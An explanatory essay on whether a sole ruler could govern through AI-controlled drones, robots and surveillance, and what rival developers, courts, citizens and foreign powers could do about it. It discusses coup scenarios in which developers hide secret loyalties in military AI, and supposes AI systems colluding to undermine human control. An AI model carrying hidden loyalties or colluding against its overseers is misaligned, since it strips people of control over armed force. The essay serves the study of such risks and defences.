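# External and rival checks on a state ruled through automated force

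## What is the argument that one person could rule by automated force, and what does it leave out?

Automated force means drones, robots, surveillance and command software that do the coercive work of soldiers and police with few or no human operators. Some writers on AI policy argue that it could let a sole ruler (one person, or a group of a few people, whose orders the machines obey) govern a country without the cooperation of anyone who carries a weapon. No such regime exists. The argument combines facts about how dictatorships have worked with a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and the evidence for the forecast is much weaker.

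### Why rulers have needed other people

Coercion today depends on enforcers, the soldiers, police officers and officials who carry it out and could refuse to. Thorough repression has required many of them. The Stasi, East Germany's state security service, had almost 100,000 regular employees by 1989 and between 500,000 and two million informants, according to CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020), a think-tank study of technology and autocracy. The country had about 16 million people, so between one in 27 and one in eight East Germans worked or informed for the service.

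An enforcer can refuse without open mutiny. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, points to bureaucrats who delay orders, leak information and decline to cooperate, and warns that autocrats could use AI surveillance to find and remove them. That would weaken refusal even before robots replaced anyone.

Selectorate theory is political scientists' formal account of this dependence. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, distinguish two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. If coalition members defect to a rival and the ruler cannot quickly replace them, the ruler falls. The coalition can be tiny even where everybody votes. In Saddam Hussein's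 Iraq, it consisted of the Republican Guard and Hussein's kinsmen.

Members of a small coalition get private rewards, such as chances for corruption. A member who defects may lose them, because the next ruler may not include the defector in the new coalition. In the simplest case, a challenger fills W places in the new coalition at random from a selectorate of S people, so the defector's chance of a place is W/S. With a thousand places and a million candidates, that is one in a thousand, and most members will stay loyal to a bad ruler at those odds. In a democracy, where the coalition is about half the electorate, the chance is about one in two, so loyalty is weak. The ruler needs to give the coalition just enough that defection is not worth it. Bueno de Mesquita said in a talk, Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), that leaders would always prefer a smaller coalition,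 though the threat of a mass uprising can push them to widen it.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the theory's statistical tests suffer from omitted variable bias, meaning that they leave out factors that could account for the results. This criticism applies to the claim that coalition size explains most of democracy's effects. The more modest claim that a ruler needs somebody's support and can lose it does not rest on those tests.

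### The argument, premise by premise

The main statement of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

1. Every dictator so far has depended on enforcers and other subordinates.
2. Subordinates can refuse, and the prospect of refusal has limited what rulers do.
3. AI systems could do the subordinates' work and obey one person.
4. So a ruler with such systems would face no refusal, and the last check on that ruler would disappear.

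Most of the argument supports the third premise. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers. It then describes several ways one person could gain control of such a force. A head of state, as commander-in-chief, could press for military systems that follow the head of state's orders, and designers rushed by an international crisis might never settle what the systems should do when those orders conflict with the law. The head of an AI company could build in a hidden loyalty that takes effect only after an army has deployed the systems. Someone with a large lead in hacking could take over machines that belong to others, and someone with a large lead in weapons research could secretly build a private force.

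The army doesn't have to be fully automated, either. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters kept other forces from intervening. The new ruler could then continue automating. AI workers would replace striking civil servants and eventually the ruler's own allies, so what selectorate theory calls the winning coalition would shrink towards nobody.

The premises do not support the word "last" in the fourth step. Forethought itself calls human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a "crucial check on power", which allows for other checks.

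### What the conclusion does not cover

All four steps of the argument concern people inside the ruler's own apparatus. A ruler needs a winning coalition to survive, but neither having one nor ceasing to need one has ever guaranteed survival. Saddam Hussein was deposed in 2003 by an American-led invasion, not by his own small coalition.

Forethought discusses other countries mainly as safeguards to put in place before a coup. For example, allied governments could oversee a national AI project, or several countries could develop frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) so that no one country decides alone. Its main point about what foreigners could do after a coup is pessimistic. Very rapid AI progress might make one country so dominant that whoever seized it could go on to control the rest of the world. That is a serious possibility for the country at the frontier, which Forethought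 takes to be the United States now and possibly China later. The argument is much weaker for a middling autocracy that buys its drones, rents its AI and has better-armed neighbours on every side.

A check on a ruler can work in three ways. It can split the ruler's supporters, so that enforcers refuse orders or change sides. It can cut off what the force needs, such as money, spare parts or computing power, by withholding it or destroying its source. Or it can defeat the force directly, by outfighting it or by killing or capturing the person it obeys. This is a working scheme, not an established typology, and one actor may use more than one method.

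| Actor | What it could do | How the check works |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holders of advanced AI at home | Withhold AI systems from the ruler, or field their own | Cutting off supply; defeating the force |
| Citizens and insurgents | Strike, protest, or fight with drones and AI of their own | Splitting supporters; defeating the force |
| Foreign armies | Invade, bomb, or arm the opposition | Defeating the force |
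| Foreign saboteurs and hackers | Disable data centres, networks and software | Cutting off supply |
| Governments that impose sanctions | Block trade, finance and recognition | Splitting supporters; cutting off supply |
| Foreign makers of chips and parts | Stop sales, repairs and updates | Cutting off supply |

Automation makes it harder to split the ruler's supporters because, as Forethought argues, there are fewer of them to split. A protest that shames conscripts into lowering their rifles has no effect on a machine built to obey its owner.

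Cutting off a regime's supplies may become more effective as machines replace soldiers. An infantryman needs food, ammunition and pay, which most states can provide from their own resources. A fleet of AI-controlled drones needs chips, batteries, motors, electricity, data centres and regularly updated software, and very few countries make all of these. Stead and Hobbs write in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that one Taiwanese company makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. A regime would be less exposed if it had large stockpiles and its own industry, and much less exposed if it had robots that could build more robots.

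Whether outsiders could defeat the force directly is an open question, because it depends on relative strength. Automation might make a ruler's army far more powerful, but it might also do the same for a neighboring country's army.

### Seizing a country, holding it, and holding it indefinitely

"Ruling by automated force" can mean any of three feats, and they make very different demands.

Seizing a country takes surprise and a modest amount of force in the right places. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, by the count Forethought uses. A coup can be over in days, which gives foreign governments little time to respond.

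Holding the country for years is harder than seizing it. The ruler has to police a whole population, keep an economy running that can pay for and repair the machines, and withstand whatever foreign governments do in response. Forethought expects AI workers to deal with strikes and civil disobedience, but that requires automating far more than the army. As long as people still run the power stations and ports, they can refuse to work. Drones also wear out, and rival states bring out better ones.

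To rule indefinitely, a regime would have to survive everything that has ended earlier regimes, including the ruler's death. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could use AI systems to preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. Stead and Hobbs similarly argue that values could persist in AI systems after a leader dies or a society changes its mind. They also observe that economic or military challenges from rival countries have often brought down leaders, and that a self-reinforcing AI lead could end such challenges. These accounts describe how permanent rule might come about but don't estimate how likely it is, and no historical case comes close to testing them.

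A ruler with a national monopoly on advanced AI has sole control of it within one country, while other countries also have it. Such a ruler may face no armed equal at home but several abroad. A worldwide monopoly would leave no outside power with anything comparable. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a careers organisation's survey of the problem, similarly points out that someone who seized power over one institution could still be far from controlling all the important decisions, because even the most powerful government doesn't make all of those today. The difference between the two monopolies should matter most for indefinite rule, since foreign rivals would then have decades to catch up.

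### Doubts about whether machines can replace enforcers

The third premise is itself in dispute, and in October 2026 several writers attacked it from different directions.

Armies change slowly. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, is a former company commander in the US military, which has over two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms, and thinks AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Pilots still largely operate the drones that armies call AI-enabled, and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department ran part of its nuclear command system on 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

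Steckler's subject is rogue AI, however, and a human ruler starts from a better position because a head of state can buy new equipment instead of hacking the old. Steckler's point about time still applies, since replacing the equipment takes years, and during those years most of the force still has human crews who can refuse orders. Forethought would reply that a few automated battalions are enough, but the coups it cites worked because the other troops stayed out. A partly automated coup therefore still depends on what human soldiers decide, at least on the first day.

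Surveillance, the most mature part of automated force, does not remove the need for people either. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers to watch, but that they still rely on henchmen who can shirk, defect or disobey to carry out coercion. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), AI-driven street cameras in Iran failed to prevent the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Despite its surveillance, the regime still depended on people willing to shoot, but little can be inferred from this about a state with an army of armed robots, which Iran did not have.

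Anastasopoulos and Lian add that surveillance is error-prone and that better AI will not fix this. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is right 99 per cent of the time. It will catch nearly all of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, which breeds resentment and overwhelms the police with false leads. The arithmetic is correct but depends heavily on the error rate, since at 99.99 per cent accuracy the same scan would flag only about a hundred innocent people. A ruler would still have to trade false alarms against missed threats, but the trade-off would be far less severe.

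The most direct objection to the argument comes from the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, writing in *Foreign Affairs*. Gunitsky (2026) summarises their case in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Dictators have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a capable general is also better able to plot against them. AI offers two ways to avoid this choice: monitoring subordinates more closely or doing without them. Monitoring has already met resistance. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records across more than 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials for suspected embezzlement or nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

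A ruler who replaces subordinates with machines comes to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain them. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who came to install and depose emperors. Their work is too technical for the ruler to judge, so they could delay an alert by a few hours, or have a recognition system fail at a convenient moment, without anyone in the palace knowing. They are also hard to replace. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin offered tech workers draft deferments and subsidised mortgages. Selectorate theory suggests why this is dangerous for a ruler. Members of a small coalition stay loyal when many people could replace them. Few people could replace the engineers, so one who defects can expect the next ruler to need engineers just as badly.

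The strength of this objection depends on how capable the AI becomes. Gunitsky says that AI systems will need human staff "at least for the foreseeable future", but mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects them to become fully autonomous soon. In Forethought's scenarios, AI can do AI research by itself, so the ruler could dismiss the engineers as well. The ruler would then have to trust systems that no human in the regime fully understood. Forethought's warning about hidden loyalties also applies to rulers, because whoever built the systems may have kept a way to command them.

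## Could rival holders of advanced AI inside the country stop a would-be sole ruler?

A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines has to trust whoever built their AI. If one developer builds all of it, nobody else in the country may be able to tell what the machines will do in a crisis. If several developers have AI of similar quality, they can examine one another's work, and some can refuse to help the ruler.

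Few countries have several developers of advanced AI. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts forty notable AI models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe. China's developers are probably less able than American ones to resist their government, which plans to move technologies such as AI quickly into the army through "military-civil fusion". For now, rival developers are a possible check mainly on a would-be ruler of the United States.

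### What a rival developer could do

Rivals could look for hidden loyalties in one another's systems. Forethought recommends alignment audits, in which outsiders check a model for objectives its developer has concealed. The auditors would need access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history, because inserting a loyalty may take a very specific technique. They would also need AI about as capable as the system they are auditing. If one project is far ahead, only its own AI can audit its systems, and that AI may have the same hidden loyalty. Projects of similar ability could also have their systems monitor each other in high-stakes settings.

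A rival could also help defend networks and weapons. To prevent a plotter from hacking the army's machines, Forethought wants the people who secure critical systems to get powerful hacking AI before anyone else. It also wants several parties to monitor how they use it, because someone responsible for patching flaws could secretly leave a few open to exploit later.

Developers could also give the ruler's opponents AI as good as the ruler's. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains why this would help in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. When a head of state dismantles a democracy from within, courts and legislators usually push back for years. A head of state who alone had powerful AI for political strategy would have a large advantage in that contest. Forethought would therefore give such AI to representatives of every political party, and the same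 reasoning extends to courts and regional governments. This AI would help a legislature in a slow struggle over laws and appointments, but it would be much less useful if armed drones surrounded the building.

Finally, a developer could refuse to supply the ruler. This works only if every capable developer refuses, because the ruler needs just one seller. Exposing a rival's hidden loyalty takes only one honest developer, provided that somebody with the power to act believes the warning.

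### Buying military AI from several suppliers

Forethought proposes spreading the production of an army's robots across suppliers, so that no supplier that had corrupted its machines would have enough of them to carry out a coup. The AI also has to come from several projects. If all the manufacturers used one project's AI to design and pilot their robots, that project could corrupt every brand at once, and a hacker who found one flaw might be able to exploit it across the whole army. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch under human control, which engineers would hard-code so that it works even if training fails to make the AI behave as intended.

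Buying from several suppliers protects against secret loyalties but does little about open ones. If a head of state persuades the army to buy only machines that obey him or her, every supplier will deliver machines that do. Forethought proposes dividing command to address that danger. Junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, or a large group could act only on orders that several officials had approved and that a court might also be able to veto.

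Davidson also says in the interview that a plotter might need only a tenth of the force if the other nine-tenths did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Human troops have stayed out of coups when they believed the plotters had already won. A cautious engineer could easily design a military robot to do nothing when its orders conflict. If a country bought equal numbers of such robots from ten suppliers, one supplier that had cheated could still take over while the other nine suppliers' robots did nothing.

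Under one of Forethought's more speculative rules, autonomous weapons could not fire on the country's own citizens but could fight AI systems inside its borders. This might help, because machines from the nine honest suppliers could then resist those from the tenth. Somebody would still have to order them to do so within hours, while the plotter claimed to be the lawful commander.

### How much a few months' lead is worth

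These checks depend on the developers staying close in capability. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that they may not. People will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, but developers will make far more progress in a few months once AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company slightly ahead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research could soon have systems that make all its competitors' systems useless against them. The army and the police would then depend on that one company, which could exploit its position through weapons of its own or hidden loyalties in its AI.

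The arithmetic behind this is simple. If capability doubles at regular intervals and one developer follows the other's path after a fixed delay, then

gap = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

where the gap is the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Capability doubles every | Gap from a three-month lead | Gap from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
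| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

A small lead could grow quickly. Suppose two developers are three months apart and each doubles its capability every year, so the leader is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower. The leader then reaches the point at which capability doubles every month. When the follower reaches that point three months later, the leader is eight times as capable, even though the follower is still only three months behind.

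The formula leaves out a lot. Capability has no agreed unit, though one could think of it as the amount of research or hacking a developer's AI can do in a day. Eight times the capability may not be enough to defeat a rival backed by the army, the police and the courts. The follower may also steal or copy the leader's methods, and a chip shortage could slow both developers. The monthly doubling is an illustration, and nobody knows how fast progress would become or how long it would stay fast.

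In late 2026 the leaders are still fairly close on public tests. On the standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 per cent, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Astra scored 100 per cent with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, so the choice of set-up mattered more than the gap between the companies. Meta was further behind. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, scored Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index in November and Muse Wonder, one of two models Meta introduced in October as its most capable, at 44.

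The same test also shows how far a delay can set a developer back. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 per cent, so a developer still at the March level in November would have scored almost zero. Public scores may also understate a lead because companies, as Forethought notes, use their models internally for months before releasing them.

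Governments could try to keep several companies' AI about equally advanced. Cotra thinks this would be hard to do precisely and would make the race more dangerous, and prefers two other legal requirements. Companies would have to sell any customer the same models they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. An outside party would need to verify compliance with both.

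The two measures depend on each other. Under the sales rule alone, everyone could buy the leader's best model but would also be exposed to any loyalty hidden in it. The sales rule also conflicts with Forethought's advice to keep the most dangerous military and hacking capabilities away from the general public. A compromise would be to guarantee access only for rival developers, legislators and auditors, though this would protect less than a fully open market.

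### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI developer may be able to check a ruler but not be free to do so. In 2026 the American government punished one of its AI suppliers for refusing its terms, and the case is the best available evidence of what refusing can achieve.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the models.

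In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to cover. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave it three days to agree.

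Hegseth made two threats that are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, allowing the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The government had previously applied that label only to companies from adversary nations, such as China's Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026).

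Competitors soon took the work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal and claimed to have secured the same protections and more. But its stated remedy if the government broke the terms was to end the contract, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems.

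Because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures and then, on 27 August, ruled for the company on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in question concerned sabotage by adversaries, and the government's whole case that Anthropic posed a threat was a four-page memo, dated after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

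On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion under the other designation, which rested on a broader 2018 law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a fuller account of the opinion. The majority held that Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive, because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI policy, whereas Lin had found retaliation for speech. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as covering only deliberate subversion and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic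 would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, although Lin has set aside the other designation.

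Joel Thayer makes a serious argument for the government's side in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says a company can decline the military's business, but can't expect to be part of its systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company, and a veto that could block a dictator could also block an elected government. The Pentagon was also asking only for lawful uses. The dispute therefore tests a supplier's leverage over a government, but not how the supplier would fare against a sole ruler.

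That leverage was limited and slow to take effect. Anthropic could not alter or shut down the models it had already delivered, so it could only withhold the next version. The appeals court's majority remarked that the Pentagon can't use AI that remains "trapped in amber", and the formula above gives a rough estimate of how far behind a ruler would fall without new models. After a year, the gap would be a factor of two if capability doubled yearly, and about 4,000 if it doubled monthly. But the ruler would fall this far behind only if every good developer refused to sell, and eight companies were willing to sell.

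The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. The day after the designation became formal, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with strong hacking abilities, and according to news reports the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. A developer with technology no competitor can match is harder to punish, but it is also closer to becoming the threat itself, which is what worries Cotra.

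Anthropic's main protection so far has come from a judge, but a would-be sole ruler would probably either ignore court rulings or try to subdue the courts before confronting the developers.

### Nationalisation and emergency powers

A government that cannot persuade a developer could take control of it. Using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, as threatened, would have left the company privately owned but unable to refuse. Full nationalisation would also give the state the models and data centres. A commenter on Cotra's essay, writing as Linch, thought a company was much less likely to overpower the state than to be partly or fully nationalised, with the executive deciding in detail how AI systems should behave.

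Governments could have respectable reasons for doing this. Forethought mentions keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and rival states, and pooling scarce computing power. A US congressional commission has already called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

But merging the developers into one project would remove most of the checks that rivals provide. No outside team or competitor would have AI good enough to audit or monitor the project's systems. Without competitors for market share, the project would have less reason to share its best work. Any flaw or hidden loyalty in its systems would reach the whole government and army. Someone other than the president could also benefit. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the director of a single federal project secretly secures the loyalty of the army's machines and uses them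 to surround the White House.

Forethought advises against a merger unless other dangers make it necessary. If one happens anyway, a partnership with private companies would be better than state ownership, and several organisations should be able to sell access to the systems the merged project trains. Legislative committees and courts should oversee the project, and no single official should have too much power to decide alone.

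Emergency powers could make a takeover faster, so a ruler who wanted to seize the AI developers would have good reason to declare an emergency first. Forethought warns that war, a pandemic or political unrest may lead a head of state to deploy AI with little scrutiny. Courts also tend to defer more to governments at such times. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's exclusion during the case, partly because it didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

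A would-be sole ruler would have few companies to seize. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The main obstacle would be the engineers, for as long as the ruler needed them. Some have been willing to take sides. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers compete with it.

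### Would the rivals remain rivals?

Having several developers provides a check only if some of them oppose the ruler, and each has a commercial reason not to. After Anthropic refused, its competitors gained customers. Developers might think further ahead and see that a ruler who can discard even close allies will eventually not need AI companies either. But a company that expects its competitors to sell to the ruler gains little by refusing alone. Laws or contracts that bound all suppliers to the same limits would remove the temptation to sell, provided they were in force before the ruler could cancel them.

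The AI systems might also work together against the people who rely on them to check each other. Developers train their systems in broadly similar ways, and Cotra warns that this training could give the systems an incentive to undermine human control. Systems that run opposing armies might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed. The same could happen between two companies' systems inside one country. Buying from several developers protects against one dishonest chief executive, but much less against a fault they all share.

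Competition may make such faults more likely. A closer race leaves less time for alignment (making AI do what people intend) and control (containing it when it does not). Forethought accepts that a single project could spend more on safety and guard its models better. How to settle this trade-off depends on whether one thinks AI that escapes human control is more dangerous than AI that one person controls completely.

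Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, firmly believes that advanced AI should have many holders. In *All Watched Over*, published on Windows on Theory in July 2026, Barak argues that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a company that takes safety seriously or a well-behaved AI. Barak credits the United States' 250-year survival to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents. Barak accepts that the dangers of AI are real, but notes that the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era and the terrorists the National Security Agency was tracking when Edward Snowden worked there were real too. Barak thinks the responses to those threats were not worth the freedoms given up. Barak also doubts that central control could be a temporary stage towards something freer, since violent revolutions have often ended in authoritarian rule.

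The historical comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument, because a country can survive some spies and terrorists, whereas people who favour central control fear an accident from which nobody recovers. Barak's point about temporary powers is stronger because it applies however great the danger is. But the essay does not explain how to keep several developers at similar levels of capability. Barak also expects AI to keep getting larger and more expensive, which reduces the number of organisations that can afford to build it.

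## Could citizens or insurgents with AI and drones resist automated force?

If no developer stops a would-be sole ruler, the country's own people may still try. People without weapons or AI have brought down many dictators, often because the dictator's supporters stopped cooperating. Armed robots that obeyed the dictator would fire on crowds even when human police would refuse. In October 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had tried to steal an election in Serbia, the police pretended not to hear an order to fire on unarmed crowds outside parliament. Activists with stolen walkie-talkies heard the order too, saw that nobody was obeying it and declared victory, as Chenoweth (2025) recounts in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*.

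### How unarmed movements have won

The best-known evidence comes from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them sought to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. The study counts each campaign once, in the year it peaked, and treats it as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. The success rate was 53 per cent for mainly nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent for violent ones.

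Where regimes responded with violence, defections by security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. Stephan and Chenoweth counted only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders as defections, not individual desertions. They found that nonviolent methods had no significant effect on whether security forces defected, although they had expected soldiers to be more reluctant to shoot unarmed crowds than armed rebels. Even millions of protesters can lose when the forces keep shooting, as Iran's did in January 2026.

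Defections occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so nearly half succeeded without one. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians may have changed sides instead, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. This is only somewhat encouraging for people who might face machines, because a ruler whose army is still obedient may give way if he doubts it will stay obedient, and a ruler with machines would have fewer such doubts.

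The famous comparison between peaceful and violent methods is also weaker than its reputation. Police crush some peaceful movements before anyone records them, which inflates the apparent success rate of peaceful movements, and Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found misreported results and estimates that shifted with modest changes to the statistical model. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They don't dispute the point that matters here, that unarmed movements have sometimes toppled armed regimes.

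Such victories have become rarer. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that up to 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded since 2010. The rate for violent campaigns since 2010 is 8 per cent. Chenoweth at first mostly blamed the movements. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers also relied heavily on street protests and on social media, where the police could watch them.

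By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to what governments had learned. They now teach police and soldiers that a protester who puts a carnation in their gun barrel is working for a foreign enemy. They pay off the inner circle, split up the security services so that a mutiny in one doesn't spread, and purge anyone they suspect. Rulers were already getting better at preventing police and soldiers from refusing orders before automation could remove that risk.

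### Strikes, taxes and sabotage

Even if machines replaced every human enforcer, the engineers who maintain the machines could still refuse orders for as long as the ruler needed them, and so could anyone else whose work keeps the regime going.

Strikes are therefore the most important unarmed method left. Chenoweth's research suggests that strikes and boycotts often weaken a regime more than mass demonstrations do, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). If enough people stay at home for three days, the economy can stop, and there is no crowd to shoot at. In February 2020 Hong Kong hospital workers went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China against the coronavirus, and it closed all but three checkpoints. But the strikers changed only a policy, and a few months later Beijing imposed a harsh national-security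 law on the city.

A ruler could use armed machines to drive strikers back to work. Forcing people into a power station is easier than making them run it well, and a guard who doesn't understand the job can't tell sabotage from an honest mistake. Still, dictatorships have kept many mines and factories going with forced labour, so a strike would have to be large, and would probably have to succeed quickly.

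Refusing to pay taxes is a weaker method. Modern governments collect much of their revenue through employers and banks, and a government that controls the banks could take the money directly. Governments funded by oil hardly need taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence without a coup, describes how these "rentier states" use their income to keep elites and the army loyal while citizens take less part in politics. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages, and its government could become as independent of its citizens as oil states are.

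Sabotage needs neither large numbers nor sympathy inside the regime. It may work better against machines than against soldiers, who can improvise when the electricity or the network fails. But Chenoweth notes that movements with a violent fringe tend to do worse, because violence brings indiscriminate repression and makes the victims of that repression look less innocent. A sole ruler who needed few supporters would worry less about how the repression looked, but people living near the damage would still suffer reprisals.

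All these methods become less effective as machines take over ordinary work. If robots replaced soldiers while people still ran the ports, hospitals and power grid, the ruler would be safe from mutiny but could still fall to a long general strike. If AI and robots did that work too, a strike would no longer threaten the ruler. So far AI has taken over keyboard work much faster than physical work, which leaves dockers and electricians with more leverage than clerks.

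Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, considers the large-scale automation of labour the greatest threat to democracies, and automated armies a contributing factor. A forum essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, suggests that ordinary people may have had unusual power only since industrialisation, which gathered workers in cities, where they could organise and strike, and made states depend on taxing them. On that view, automation could remove most of citizens' leverage under an elected government, before anyone tried to seize power.

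### Cheap drones in Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and put down the protests that followed, and many of its opponents took up arms. The resulting conflict became the world's second most intensive drone war, after Ukraine.

The rebels were the first to use drones effectively. They made decisive gains in 2023 with Chinese-made commercial drones they had adapted to carry weapons, according to The Star's *Learning from Myanmar's rebels, junta builds new Chinese drone fleet* (2024). In Operation 1027, a joint offensive that began that October, they captured 28 towns and threatened Mandalay, the country's second-largest city, according to *Ahead of elections, Myanmar’s military capitalizes on foreign support* by ACLED, a research group that tracks armed conflicts.

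The army then bought the same kinds of drones in much larger numbers. In DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's 2025 report on the drone war, said the army can order a thousand drones from China at once, while resistance groups try to get two in three months. DW also reported that supply problems and jammers, which cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, were crippling the rebels' fleets. The rebels had few jammers or air defences of their own, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’* (2025), while the army appeared to have 19 models of drone.

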